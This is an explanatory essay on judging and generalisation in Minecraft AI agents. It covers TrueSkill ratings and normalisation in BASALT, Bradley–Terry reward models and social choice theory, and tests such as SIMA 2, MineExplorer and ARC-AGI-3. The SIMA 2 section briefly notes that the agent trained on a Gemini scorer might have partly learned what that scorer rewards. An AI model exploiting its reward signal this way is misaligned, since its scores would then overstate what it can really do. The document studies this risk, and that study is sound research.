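The ratings come from TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed for players of online games. Each agent has a mean μ, the best estimate of its skill, and a standard deviation σ, the uncertainty in that estimate. An agent's performance varies between matches, so TrueSkill adds random noise with standard deviation β to each performance. The agent with the better performance wins the match.

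The usual starting values are μ = 25, σ = 25/3 and β = 25/6. Suppose two new agents each build a house and a judge prefers the first. Ignoring draws, we begin with the combined uncertainty about the match:

$$c = \sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2} = \sqrt{2(25/6)^2 + 2(25/3)^2} \approx 13.2$$

The winner's mean then rises by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c} \times \frac{\varphi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_{\text{winner}} - \mu_{\text{loser}}}{c}$$

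where φ(*t*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *t* and Φ(*t*) is the area under the curve to the left of *t*. The two means are equal, so *t* is 0 and the second fraction is 0.399/0.5, or about 0.80. The first fraction is 69.4/13.2, or about 5.3. The winner therefore gains 4.2 points and moves to 29.2, while the loser drops to 20.8. Both standard deviations fall from 8.3 to 7.2, because the match has provided some information about each agent.

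The next result changes the means more if it is a surprise. TrueSkill now gives the first agent a 76% chance of beating the second again. If the first agent wins, its mean rises by only 1.8. If the second agent wins, its mean rises by 5.7 and the first agent's falls by the same amount, which puts the second agent ahead, 26.5 to 23.5.

The organisers choose the matches they expect to be most informative, and continue until the ranking is reasonably stable. In 2021, the standard deviation of an agent's rating was typically about 0.7 by that point. Elo, the rating system used in chess, has no such measure of uncertainty, which is one reason *BEDD* gives for using TrueSkill.

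To put the tasks on a common scale, the organisers take an agent's rating *x*, subtract the average rating *m* for that task, and divide by the standard deviation *s* of all the agents' ratings:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{x - m}{\max(s, 1)}$$

The plan in the proposal was to divide by *s* itself. Shah and colleagues explain in their retrospective that if all the agents behaved alike, *s* would be tiny and dividing by it would turn small differences into large ones, so they never divided by less than 1. This was sensible for the 2021 house task, where the best and worst entries were only 0.30 points apart, less than half the typical uncertainty in a single rating.

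An agent's final score is the average of its four normalised scores. In 2022 the organisers added them up instead, which ranks the agents in the same order.

### How a third agent can decide the winner

Shah and colleagues normalise the ratings so that no single task has too much influence. But the average and standard deviation used to do this depend on every agent in the contest, so an agent with no chance of winning can change the order of the others.

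| Agent | Task 1 rating | Task 2 rating | Task 1 normalised | Task 2 normalised | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 1.22 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| B | 20 | 30 | −1.22 | 1.07 | −0.08 |
| C | 25 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.34 | −0.67 |

A leads B by ten points on the first task and trails by ten on the second, yet A wins easily overall. C did so badly on the second task that its score widened the scale there, so B's ten-point lead counts for only 0.80, while A's lead on the first task counts for 2.45.

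If C instead gets 0 on the first task and 25 on the second, and the ratings of A and B stay the same, A and B swap final scores. B now wins with 0.75 and A gets −0.08. C is last in both cases.

Averaging the unnormalised ratings would make A and B tie in both cases. But a task on which agents' ratings differ enormously would then count for much more than one on which they get similar ratings, which the organisers wanted to avoid.

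The choice of formula also mattered in the real contest. KAIROS won in 2021 because of its waterfall score of 2.81, although another entry, obsidian, came first or second on every task. With eleven entries, the highest possible normalised score is only slightly above 3, so normalising did little to limit that task's influence.

If we apply the formula from the original proposal to the published scores, obsidian comes first with about 1.3, followed by NotYourRL with 0.9, a team called mina with 0.7, and KAIROS only fourth with 0.5. Part of this change comes from the house task, where the differences are probably noise, but obsidian would still come first without that task. The published ranking is not necessarily wrong, since an agent that makes excellent waterfalls may deserve to beat one that is fairly good at everything. But the judges never considered that question, because they only compared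 attempts at the same task, and the formula determined how those results were combined across tasks.

The result in 2022 was much more secure. GoUp won, and the runner-up, UniTeam, beat it only on the task of finding caves. That task would have had to count more than ten times as much as each of the others to change the winner.

### What one fitted reward hides

Preferences have to be combined across judges as well as across tasks, because judges can disagree about a single task. Suppose five people rank three village houses, A, B and C. Three people rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. House A would win a vote against either of the others by three to two.

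Now suppose researchers show each pair of houses to all five people and fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. Each house appears in ten comparisons.

| House | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.24 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 | 1.55 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | 0 |

The model puts B first. Training adjusts the rewards until each house's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and when every house is compared equally often, the one with the most wins gets the highest reward. B has the most wins because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted rewards predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. An agent trained on this reward would build houses like B, and its score would not show that most of the judges wanted A.

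B is a defensible choice because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas two of the five people rank A last. But whoever trains the agent may not realise they have made a choice.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this happens in general. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who gave each answer. Their theorem says that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such answers ranks the options by their *Borda count*, which for *n* options is

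$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

The Borda count is an old voting rule in which a voter's last choice gets no points, the next one up gets one, and so on. In the example, A gets six points, B seven and C two, the same as their numbers of wins.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give every option any reward, and pairs that researchers choose at random. The last assumption matters in practice. If nobody had compared B with C, the one pair on which everybody agreed, the model would have put A first instead, because A wins three to two against each of the others. BASALT's organisers choose matches for the information they provide, so we cannot use the theorem to say exactly how their ratings combine the judges' preferences.

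A fitted reward works better when people share the same taste and disagree only by mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if the hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every option, the model generally ranks the options by their average value to people. But we may not be able to tell from one set of comparisons which situation we are in. If A beats B 60% of the time, 60% of people may always prefer A, or everyone may slightly prefer A and choose it 60% of the time. The model would learn the same reward in both cases.

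### Strong feelings and false answers

A comparison also leaves out how much a person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of financial aid for poorer students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it could prevent a poorer student from finding out how to pay for college.

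Suppose an agent on a Minecraft server puts a flashing lamp above the village square. Four players like it a little (scored as +1 each), and it gives the fifth a headache (scored as −9). The average is −1, so the players are worse off on the whole, but the lamp still beats having no lamp by four votes to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

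Asking people for scores from 0 to 10 would give some indication of how strongly they feel. However, one person's 9 may be another's 6, and someone with extreme views could strongly influence the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

People can also influence a fitted reward by lying. In the house example, the three people who want A could pretend to prefer C to B, without lying about A. B would then have four wins, C five and A six, so the model would put A first.

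Paid judges have little reason to vote strategically, but contestants might. Entrants helped to judge the first round of BASALT, so a team could have voted against its strongest rival. There is no evidence that anyone did, and those votes did not decide the prizes. The first round's leaderboard had a completely different order from the final ranking, but Shah and colleagues attributed this to too few evaluations.

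### Why no voting rule settles the matter

Both examples with A, B and C have the same cause. House A beats house B by three to two in a straight vote, but adding C, which everyone considers worse than B, lets B overtake A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of problem is very hard to avoid. Suppose a rule can turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and always follows a preference that everyone shares. If the group's order of any two options also depends only on how people rank those two, the rule must copy one person's ranking.

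Social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions from their members' preferences, therefore compares the advantages and faults of different rules. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that AI developers should use this theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give, and how to combine it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research that followed, including proofs of when training on human feedback violates properties that a fair rule should have.

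In Minecraft, whose preferences are collected may matter as much as the rule for combining them. If a server's builders outnumber its parkour players by nine to one, almost any rule will favour the builders, and a contest that recruits only builders as judges will collect no one else's preferences.

### What BEDD shows about the judges

The best public record of how people judge Minecraft agents is *BEDD*, which contains the judgements from the 2022 BASALT contest. It has 3,049 comparisons of 17 agents, including two expert human players and an agent that acted at random. Sixty-five Mechanical Turk workers spent a total of 273 hours making the comparisons. The most active worker gave about 10% of the answers, so no single person's taste dominated the ratings.

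The workers needed at least 10,000 accepted tasks on Mechanical Turk and had to pass a short quiz about Minecraft, such as which creatures can hurt a player. The instructions also asked for at least five hours' experience of the game. These requirements helped exclude people who could not follow the videos, but they also made the judges unlike Minecraft players in general. Mechanical Turk accepts only adults, for example, while many players are children. The researchers did not record the judges' age, country or background, so nobody can use the data to check whether such groups judge differently.

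For houses, judges answered specific questions about the location, the choice of blocks, the match with the village's style, how attractive the house was, and whether the player had harmed the village. Including their overall choices, judges made 27,905 separate judgements across all four tasks, or about nine for each pair of videos.

These answers could help explain why people disagree. Two judges might agree that one house looks better and that its builder knocked down a villager's wall, but still choose different winners because one cares more about the wall. Researchers could test for this by checking whether different judges' overall choices depend on different questions. The answers also show differences between agents that one score would hide. GoUp created waterfalls almost as reliably as the human players, but was worse at choosing a location and taking the photograph.

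The judges had to justify every overall choice in at least 100 characters, and they wrote about 37 words on average. One wrote that the player on the right was better because it built a house, although it used the wrong type of block. That judge evidently cared more about a finished house than about matching the village. Another preferred a player that had not completed the waterfall task but at least knew how to move around, while its opponent could not climb the mountain. Many choices like this one are probably about basic competence, on which people are likely to agree, rather than taste.

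The justifications also helped the organisers find careless answers. According to Milani and colleagues, the organisers removed 417 answers, about 12% of the total, for faults such as irrelevant or duplicated text. Without this check, random clicking could have looked like disagreement about what makes a good house.

*BEDD* does not report how often two judges chose the same winner for the same pair of videos, and its data are poorly suited to working this out. With 17 agents, four tasks and at least ten worlds per task, there are more than 5,000 possible pairs, so most pairs had one judge or none. The rate of draws, which was highest for pens and houses, doesn't measure agreement between judges, because a draw means only that one judge saw no clear difference. In the first settlement-building contest, where all the judges scored the same entries, they agreed only moderately.

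*BEDD* gives two reasons for using comparisons instead of asking judges to score each video separately. The tasks are so hard that agents often complete only part of them, and it isn't obvious what score to give half a house. Researchers would also need to make sure that a score means the same thing for different agents. Comparisons avoid both problems, because a judge only has to say which half-built house is better, but they count a narrow preference as much as a strong one. The written justifications may contain some of the missing information, since a judge might mention that the losing player had wrecked the village.

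### Separate models for different groups

One way to deal with disagreement is to train a separate reward model for each group of people. In the example with five people, the model for the first three would score house A higher, and the model for the other two would score house B higher. Each person could then have an agent that builds the kind of house they like.

This would work well for houses in single-player worlds. On a shared server, though, only one building can stand in the middle of the village, so the players would still have to combine their preferences or take turns.

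It also requires much more data. *BEDD* has an average of 47 comparisons per judge, or about 12 for each task. Even the simple, consistent preference in the jumppad experiment took about 100. Researchers could pool the answers of people with similar tastes, but they would first need to identify those people. Around ten of the *BEDD* judges made more than 100 comparisons each, which might be enough to start checking whether some of them consistently want different things.

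### Reporting the spread

Another option is to keep a single model and have it report how much people's judgements vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this *distributional preference learning*. In one version, the model gives each option a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single reward, and predicts

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

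This looks very similar to TrueSkill, but TrueSkill's σ measures uncertainty about an agent's skill, and it shrinks as judges make more comparisons. Here σ measures how much an option's value varies with the hidden context, such as who is judging. If half the players love a house and half hate it, σ should stay large however many people answer. BASALT's published uncertainties are the TrueSkill kind, so a small one does not mean that the judges agreed.

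Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on people's comparisons of chatbot answers. One set of people had chosen the more helpful answer and another the less harmful one, but the model was not told which was which. The researchers measured how much of the variation in value came from the answers themselves rather than hidden context. For the version with a mean and a standard deviation, the share was 89% with only the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data, and 53% with both. The lower share for the mixed data showed that people were not all judging the same thing.

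The researchers then used the spread to make the model more cautious. They ranked answers by a value near the bottom of each distribution, so that an answer scored badly if it would be very bad under some of the hidden contexts. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, and the best cautious model did so 13.4% of the time. The cautious model was slightly less accurate at recognising helpful answers, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. Without the cautious ranking, the new models preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary one did.

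This kind of caution would help a Minecraft agent decide whether to demolish something. Most players may not mind the loss of an old shed, but its owner might be furious. The caution would be less useful for architecture, because an agent that avoided anything a few people might hate would probably build dull houses.

A large spread could come from different tastes, careless answers, or a judge who missed a hole in the wall. To find out which, researchers would have to look at the cases with the largest spread, as Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend doing before anyone deploys a model.

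### Voting

People could also vote, using a rule they have chosen openly. If they want the house that beats every other, they can compare the houses two at a time and choose the winner, which here is A. Sometimes no such house exists. If three people rank the houses ABC, BCA and CAB, from best to worst, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The voters would then need another rule to choose a house.

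Voting is easiest with a short list of options, but a reward model has to score millions of moments that nobody has voted on. Voting on general principles may therefore be more practical. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* discusses how developers could combine people's preferences into a representative *constitution*, a set of written principles that an AI system uses to judge its own behaviour. For example, a server's players could vote on whether agents may take planks from other people's chests, and an agent could apply the result to every chest it finds.

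Voting does not protect a player from the majority. If four of five players want to blow up the fifth player's tree house, both a majority vote and the Borda count favour doing so. Many servers would solve this with a rule that only the owner may destroy a building, whatever the others prefer. A reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons does not include such a rule unless its designers add one.

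### What researchers have tried in Minecraft

Minecraft researchers have mostly combined people's judgements into one score. The BASALT contests pooled all the judges' answers in TrueSkill. In 2022, KAIROS trained an agent on people's live comparisons by fitting a single reward with the Bradley–Terry formula, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem describes. The agent did badly, but so did many others, and there is no sign that disagreement between people was the reason.

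None of the leading BASALT entries that the organisers describe used separate reward models for different groups of people or modelled how much people's judgements varied. *BEDD*'s specific questions come closest to reporting this variation, but they break judgements down by the qualities of an attempt, not by who judged it.

The organisers avoided combining opinions in one part of the 2022 contest. Besides the prizes for the highest scores, each of the five advisors could give a $1,000 research prize to any team. Two chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt, and one chose KAIROS. KABasalt and KAIROS were near the bottom of the published ranking, so they would have won nothing if every prize had depended on a single combined score. Letting each advisor choose separately was easy because the organisers could afford five prizes, but it would not help five players who have to agree on one house.

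Before choosing a remedy, researchers need to know how much people disagree. They could show the same 100 pairs of finished houses to 20 people, for a total of 2,000 comparisons. *BEDD* cost just under $5 per usable comparison, so at that rate the study would cost about $10,000. Each person should also see some of the pairs twice. If people often contradicted themselves, much of the disagreement would be noise, and more comparisons would reduce it. If they chose consistently but differed from one another, more data would only give a more precise measure of the disagreement, and someone would still have to decide whose preferences the agent should follow.

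## Does success in Minecraft show generalisation to anything new?

An agent's success in Minecraft might only show that it was trained on text about the game. Few games have as much written about them online. Players have published recipe lists, guides and tutorials for much of what they do, and companies train language models on enormous amounts of text like this. When such a model digs deep to look for diamonds, it may be reproducing advice from a guide instead of working out where to dig.

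### What models already know

*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) measured this knowledge in Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. After a few examples, Codex predicted what each Minecraft item requires. Its predictions had the right ingredients for 66% of all items, and for 81% of the 37 items involved in making tools, which are more common. They had the right quantities as well for 55% of all items and 69% of the tool-making items.

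*ADAM* (2024) tested language models on the recipes, and OpenAI's GPT models did much better than the others. Training open-source models on the recipes raised their scores, so developers can teach a model this kind of knowledge without having it play the game.

Language models have probably also been trained on complaints about people who wreck other players' buildings, which weakens the proposal to test agents on a shared server. Supporters can concede that Minecraft is not really new to language models, but reply that much of the work people give these models also resembles something in their training data, so behaviour on familiar tasks is still worth measuring.

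Restricting an agent's tools does not remove what its model learned in training. The agents that Yi and colleagues kept from detecting hidden ore had no information about where the nearest diamond was, but they could still use what their model had learned from guides about roughly how deep to dig.

### SIMA 2 in two games it had not practised

Google DeepMind chose Minecraft as a test partly because models contain so much information about it. The agent in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) is a Gemini language model trained on recordings of people playing other games, then with reinforcement learning. It sees the screen, uses a keyboard and mouse, and gets no hidden data from the game. It trained in seven commercial games and three research environments. One of the games, Space Engineers, involves mining for resources and building with blocks, like Minecraft.

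The researchers kept Minecraft and a Viking survival game called ASKA out of this training. Gemini already knew what Minecraft looks like and what its items are called, so the Minecraft test measures whether an agent can use that knowledge to act. ASKA has been on sale only since June 2024, and the researchers expected it to be new to both Gemini and the agent.

The Minecraft test used 50 of MineDojo's programmatic tasks in combat, mining and crafting, with 15 starting configurations for each. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than its predecessor SIMA 1's in both Minecraft and ASKA. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed only two types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50. A type apparently counted as completed even if the agent failed most of its 15 attempts, so 26 out of 50 does not mean it succeeded in 52% of attempts.

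People who had played other video games, but not these two, succeeded at about 19% of a sample of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of 25 ASKA tasks. These figures cover only their first attempts, because people learned a game's mechanics within two or three tasks. SIMA Team suggests that the agent is approaching the level of a person playing these games for the first time, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People failed more often by running out of time, and the agent by exploring badly. The comparison also leaves out speed of improvement, which is a large part of what we want to know about an agent in a new game.

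Gemini's knowledge from reading about games was not enough to produce SIMA 2's results. Without the game training, two Gemini models succeeded at only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the ten training environments, even after the team tried to improve their prompts. SIMA 1, which had game training but lacked Gemini's knowledge, failed in Minecraft, which suggests that game training alone was not enough either. The team suspects that it failed because of the game's abstract look and the specific knowledge its tasks require. But SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 differ in other ways too, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from what Gemini had read. A cleaner experiment would test SIMA 2 in a version of Minecraft with repainted blocks and renamed items, and measure how far its score fell.

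The researchers also let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model suggested tasks, and another watched the attempts and scored them from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent at first succeeded at less than a quarter, but after several rounds of training it succeeded at all of them. Since it had trained on the same model's scores, it might partly have learned what that model rewards. But after practising on tasks that Gemini set, an agent following a person's instructions also built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than SIMA 2 had before, which is harder to explain that way. This shows that the agent can learn a new game by practising, which is a different ability from playing it well without practice.

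### Tasks that should not need a guide

Another approach keeps Minecraft but removes the tasks that depend on knowing its rules. In *MINEEXPLORER*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier Minecraft benchmarks as separated from the real world because they centre on game-specific knowledge. Some crafting recipes, for example, follow from the game's code rather than common sense.

The researchers started with 3,382 of MCU's atomic tasks. They gave a language model a summary of Minecraft's rules and used it to filter out tasks that relied on rules that differ from ordinary expectations. This left 1,497 tasks, so the model classified more than half of the original tasks as depending mainly on knowledge of Minecraft.

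They then combined the remaining tasks into chains of up to four, in which the agent has to complete some tasks before others. The instruction leaves out the earlier steps, so the agent has to work out what is missing by looking around. It might be told to mine a certain block, but not to prepare a tool first. A program checks each step, and an attempt lasts at most three minutes of game time.

The table shows the percentage of attempts in which four of the 18 models reached the final goal.

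| Model | One task | Two tasks | Three tasks | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7 | 32.7 | 20.7 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.2 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6 | 20.1 | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 2.6 |

Some drop is inevitable, because an agent has more chances to fail in a longer chain. But if the four tasks were independent and each was as easy as a single one, Claude Opus 4.6 would complete all four with probability

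$$0.777^4 \approx 0.36$$

It actually did so 12% of the time. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the chains it completed took an average of only 107 steps, about 11 seconds of the three minutes. Ju and colleagues found that most models were better at recognising what was in front of them than at deciding what to do about it. People who examined Claude Opus 4.6's failures found that the most common cause was getting lost or not finding the target.

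These results come from models that were current in early 2026. GPT-6 Astra's high score on the navigation tasks in *Mine Odyssey* suggests that newer models get lost less often, although those tasks named every place the agent had to visit.

The filter removes tasks that an agent would fail for not knowing Minecraft's odd rules, but what an agent has read about the game can still help it with the remaining tasks. For example, hitting a tree to get wood is fairly close to common sense, but it is also the first instruction in many Minecraft guides. The main results cover only the tasks that passed the filter, so they can't show how much the discarded ones would have favoured models that had read more about the game.

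Claude Opus 4.6 also did the filtering and helped construct the chains. People watched its attempts before deciding which chains to keep, and rejected about a fifth. This process may have favoured tasks that suited the model, though Ju and colleagues argue that human screening and programmed checks reduce that risk.

### Changing the rules

*ADAM* changed Minecraft's crafting recipes to separate what a model already knew from its ability to draw conclusions. Suppose a wooden pickaxe requires sand instead of sticks. Existing guides would be wrong about the recipe, so an agent that stopped trying the old one and discovered the new one would have learned it from the game instead of relying on memory.

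Changing recipes takes little work and allows a direct comparison, because the same agent can play both versions with the same controls and graphics. The difference between its scores shows how much it depended on the recipes it had read. It could still rely on other facts, such as that trees provide wood and that lava kills, so a thorough test would have to change those too. If enough of the game changed, people would have to relearn it before they could judge how well an agent was playing.

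*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) instead requires agents to establish the game's rules by experiment. A "Scientist Agent" investigates the mechanics, and a shared "knowledge book" lists the laws its experiments have confirmed. An "Engineer Agent" uses these laws to build working devices from redstone, a material that carries signals much as wire carries electricity. The engineer is instructed never to guess a law and to ask the scientist when unsure.

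This method requires an agent to produce evidence, which is useful to test. But telling a model not to guess doesn't remove what it learned in training, and if that includes the answer, choosing the right experiment is easy. The method would be more convincing if the researchers also changed some of the game's laws.

### Unfamiliar games and games built to be new

Less of an agent's knowledge applies when it moves to another game. ASKA is less familiar than Minecraft, but players in both gather materials, craft tools and fight, as they do in several of SIMA 2's training games. The researchers therefore also tried The Gunk, an adventure game in which the player clears up slime with a suction device. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions. It worked out how to use the device from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen. Commercial games usually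 include on-screen instructions like these, and players soon write guides to them, so an unfamiliar game may not remain a good test for long.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, built its own games to avoid this. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, released in March 2026, has 135 small puzzle environments with no instructions. A player has to discover how each one works and even what the goal is. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, an agent's score for a level it completes is

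$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent's actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

where the human figure at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as that person scores only 1%, so a low score can mean either that an agent failed or that it succeeded very slowly.

People solved every environment. The best model score was 0.37% in the first results and 0.50% in the foundation's revised paper in April. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

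The standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. With other software, which preserved the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. In one set of runs with that software, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the low scores earlier in the year may therefore have come from forgetting rather than an inability to understand a new game. A Minecraft agent that loses its notes halfway through building a house could look incapable for the same reason.

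More specialised help carries over less well to new environments. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in one environment with software people designed for it, and 0% in an unfamiliar one.

Even purpose-built games become less new once developers know the format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on data from the same genre.

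Scores have continued to rise since September. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the software that preserves its reasoning, and that the winner of a separate competition scored 72.56%. Such rapid progress makes it hard to argue that current models can only repeat what they have read. But each environment has a fixed goal and predictable rules, and ARC Prize says the benchmark does not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The environments also have no other players, so the way an agent solves a puzzle can't bother anyone else.

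The ideal test of learning from human preferences would be a set of games whose novelty researchers could adjust. They could train an agent on games up to novelty level 3, for example, and find that it still treated other players well at level 6 but not at level 7. There is no agreed scale for novelty. Counting changed recipes would be a start, but an agent might find one new rule about ownership harder than a hundred new recipes. The games would also have to remain understandable to people, because nobody could say what counts as considerate behaviour in a completely new game made of random pixels.

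### Transfer within Minecraft

Agents clearly transfer what they learn to new Minecraft maps. The best evidence comes from DreamerV3, because it learned to collect diamonds without human examples or text. However, it learned only that one chain of tasks. Language-model agents handle a much wider range of tasks, but their training text includes Minecraft guides. The evidence on new activities is therefore either narrow or hard to separate from prior knowledge.

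In MineExplorer's chains, models sometimes combined familiar tasks without being given the steps, but the models of early 2026 usually failed when a chain had several steps. None of these tests used an activity that players had invented after the agent's training. Until researchers run such a test, or change the game's rules thoroughly enough, we will have little evidence that agents can take up a new kind of activity in Minecraft.

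### Transfer to other games

SIMA 2 was trained in several games and then tested in Minecraft and ASKA. Its results are good evidence that practice in some games helps an agent in another, especially because ASKA was probably unfamiliar to Gemini. But they don't show that an agent trained in Minecraft would do well elsewhere. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, one with Minecraft practice and one without, and compare them in another game.

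Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks, so the training method transferred. But DreamerV3 had to learn each task separately, and the agent that found diamonds could not play an Atari game.

Minecraft scores might still predict how a model will do in other games, even if playing Minecraft teaches it nothing useful for them. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished in that order in *Mine Odyssey*, and their best scores on ARC-AGI-3's standard software follow the same order (62.7%, 30.2% and 7.8%). Astra may simply be a stronger model in general. With only three models, the match could also be a coincidence.

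### Transfer to work outside games

The evidence is weakest for work outside games. SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 in photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3, another DeepMind model. The agent practised tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. It then did better on most of the tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised, such as walking to a red mushroom. This is encouraging for navigation in more realistic surroundings, but the agent still moved with a keyboard and mouse, its actions had no physical consequences, and a Gemini model scored its attempts.

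The team hopes that such skills will eventually help robots. Yi and colleagues point out that a similar hope met a setback in research on robot navigation. Simulated agents with a perfect GPS and compass had almost solved the task of reaching a given point, but most of the difficulty returned when researchers took these away. Minecraft agents with perfect information about the blocks around them could face the same problem.

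The training that improved SIMA 2's play also made it worse at some things people use language models for. It scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test. The researchers call these losses minor and argue that the agent kept most of its reasoning ability. There was little reason to expect game training to improve these skills, so the tests don't rule out benefits elsewhere, such as in planning a long task or recovering from mistakes.

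If Minecraft is used to test learning from people, the skill that should generalise is working out what someone wants. Researchers could train an assistant on players' feedback in Minecraft, then ask it to tidy a folder of someone's documents without deleting anything the person would miss. They would also need to give the task to a copy of the model trained without that feedback. If both deleted the same files, the Minecraft training would not have transferred, even if the assistant was careful with other players' buildings in the game.
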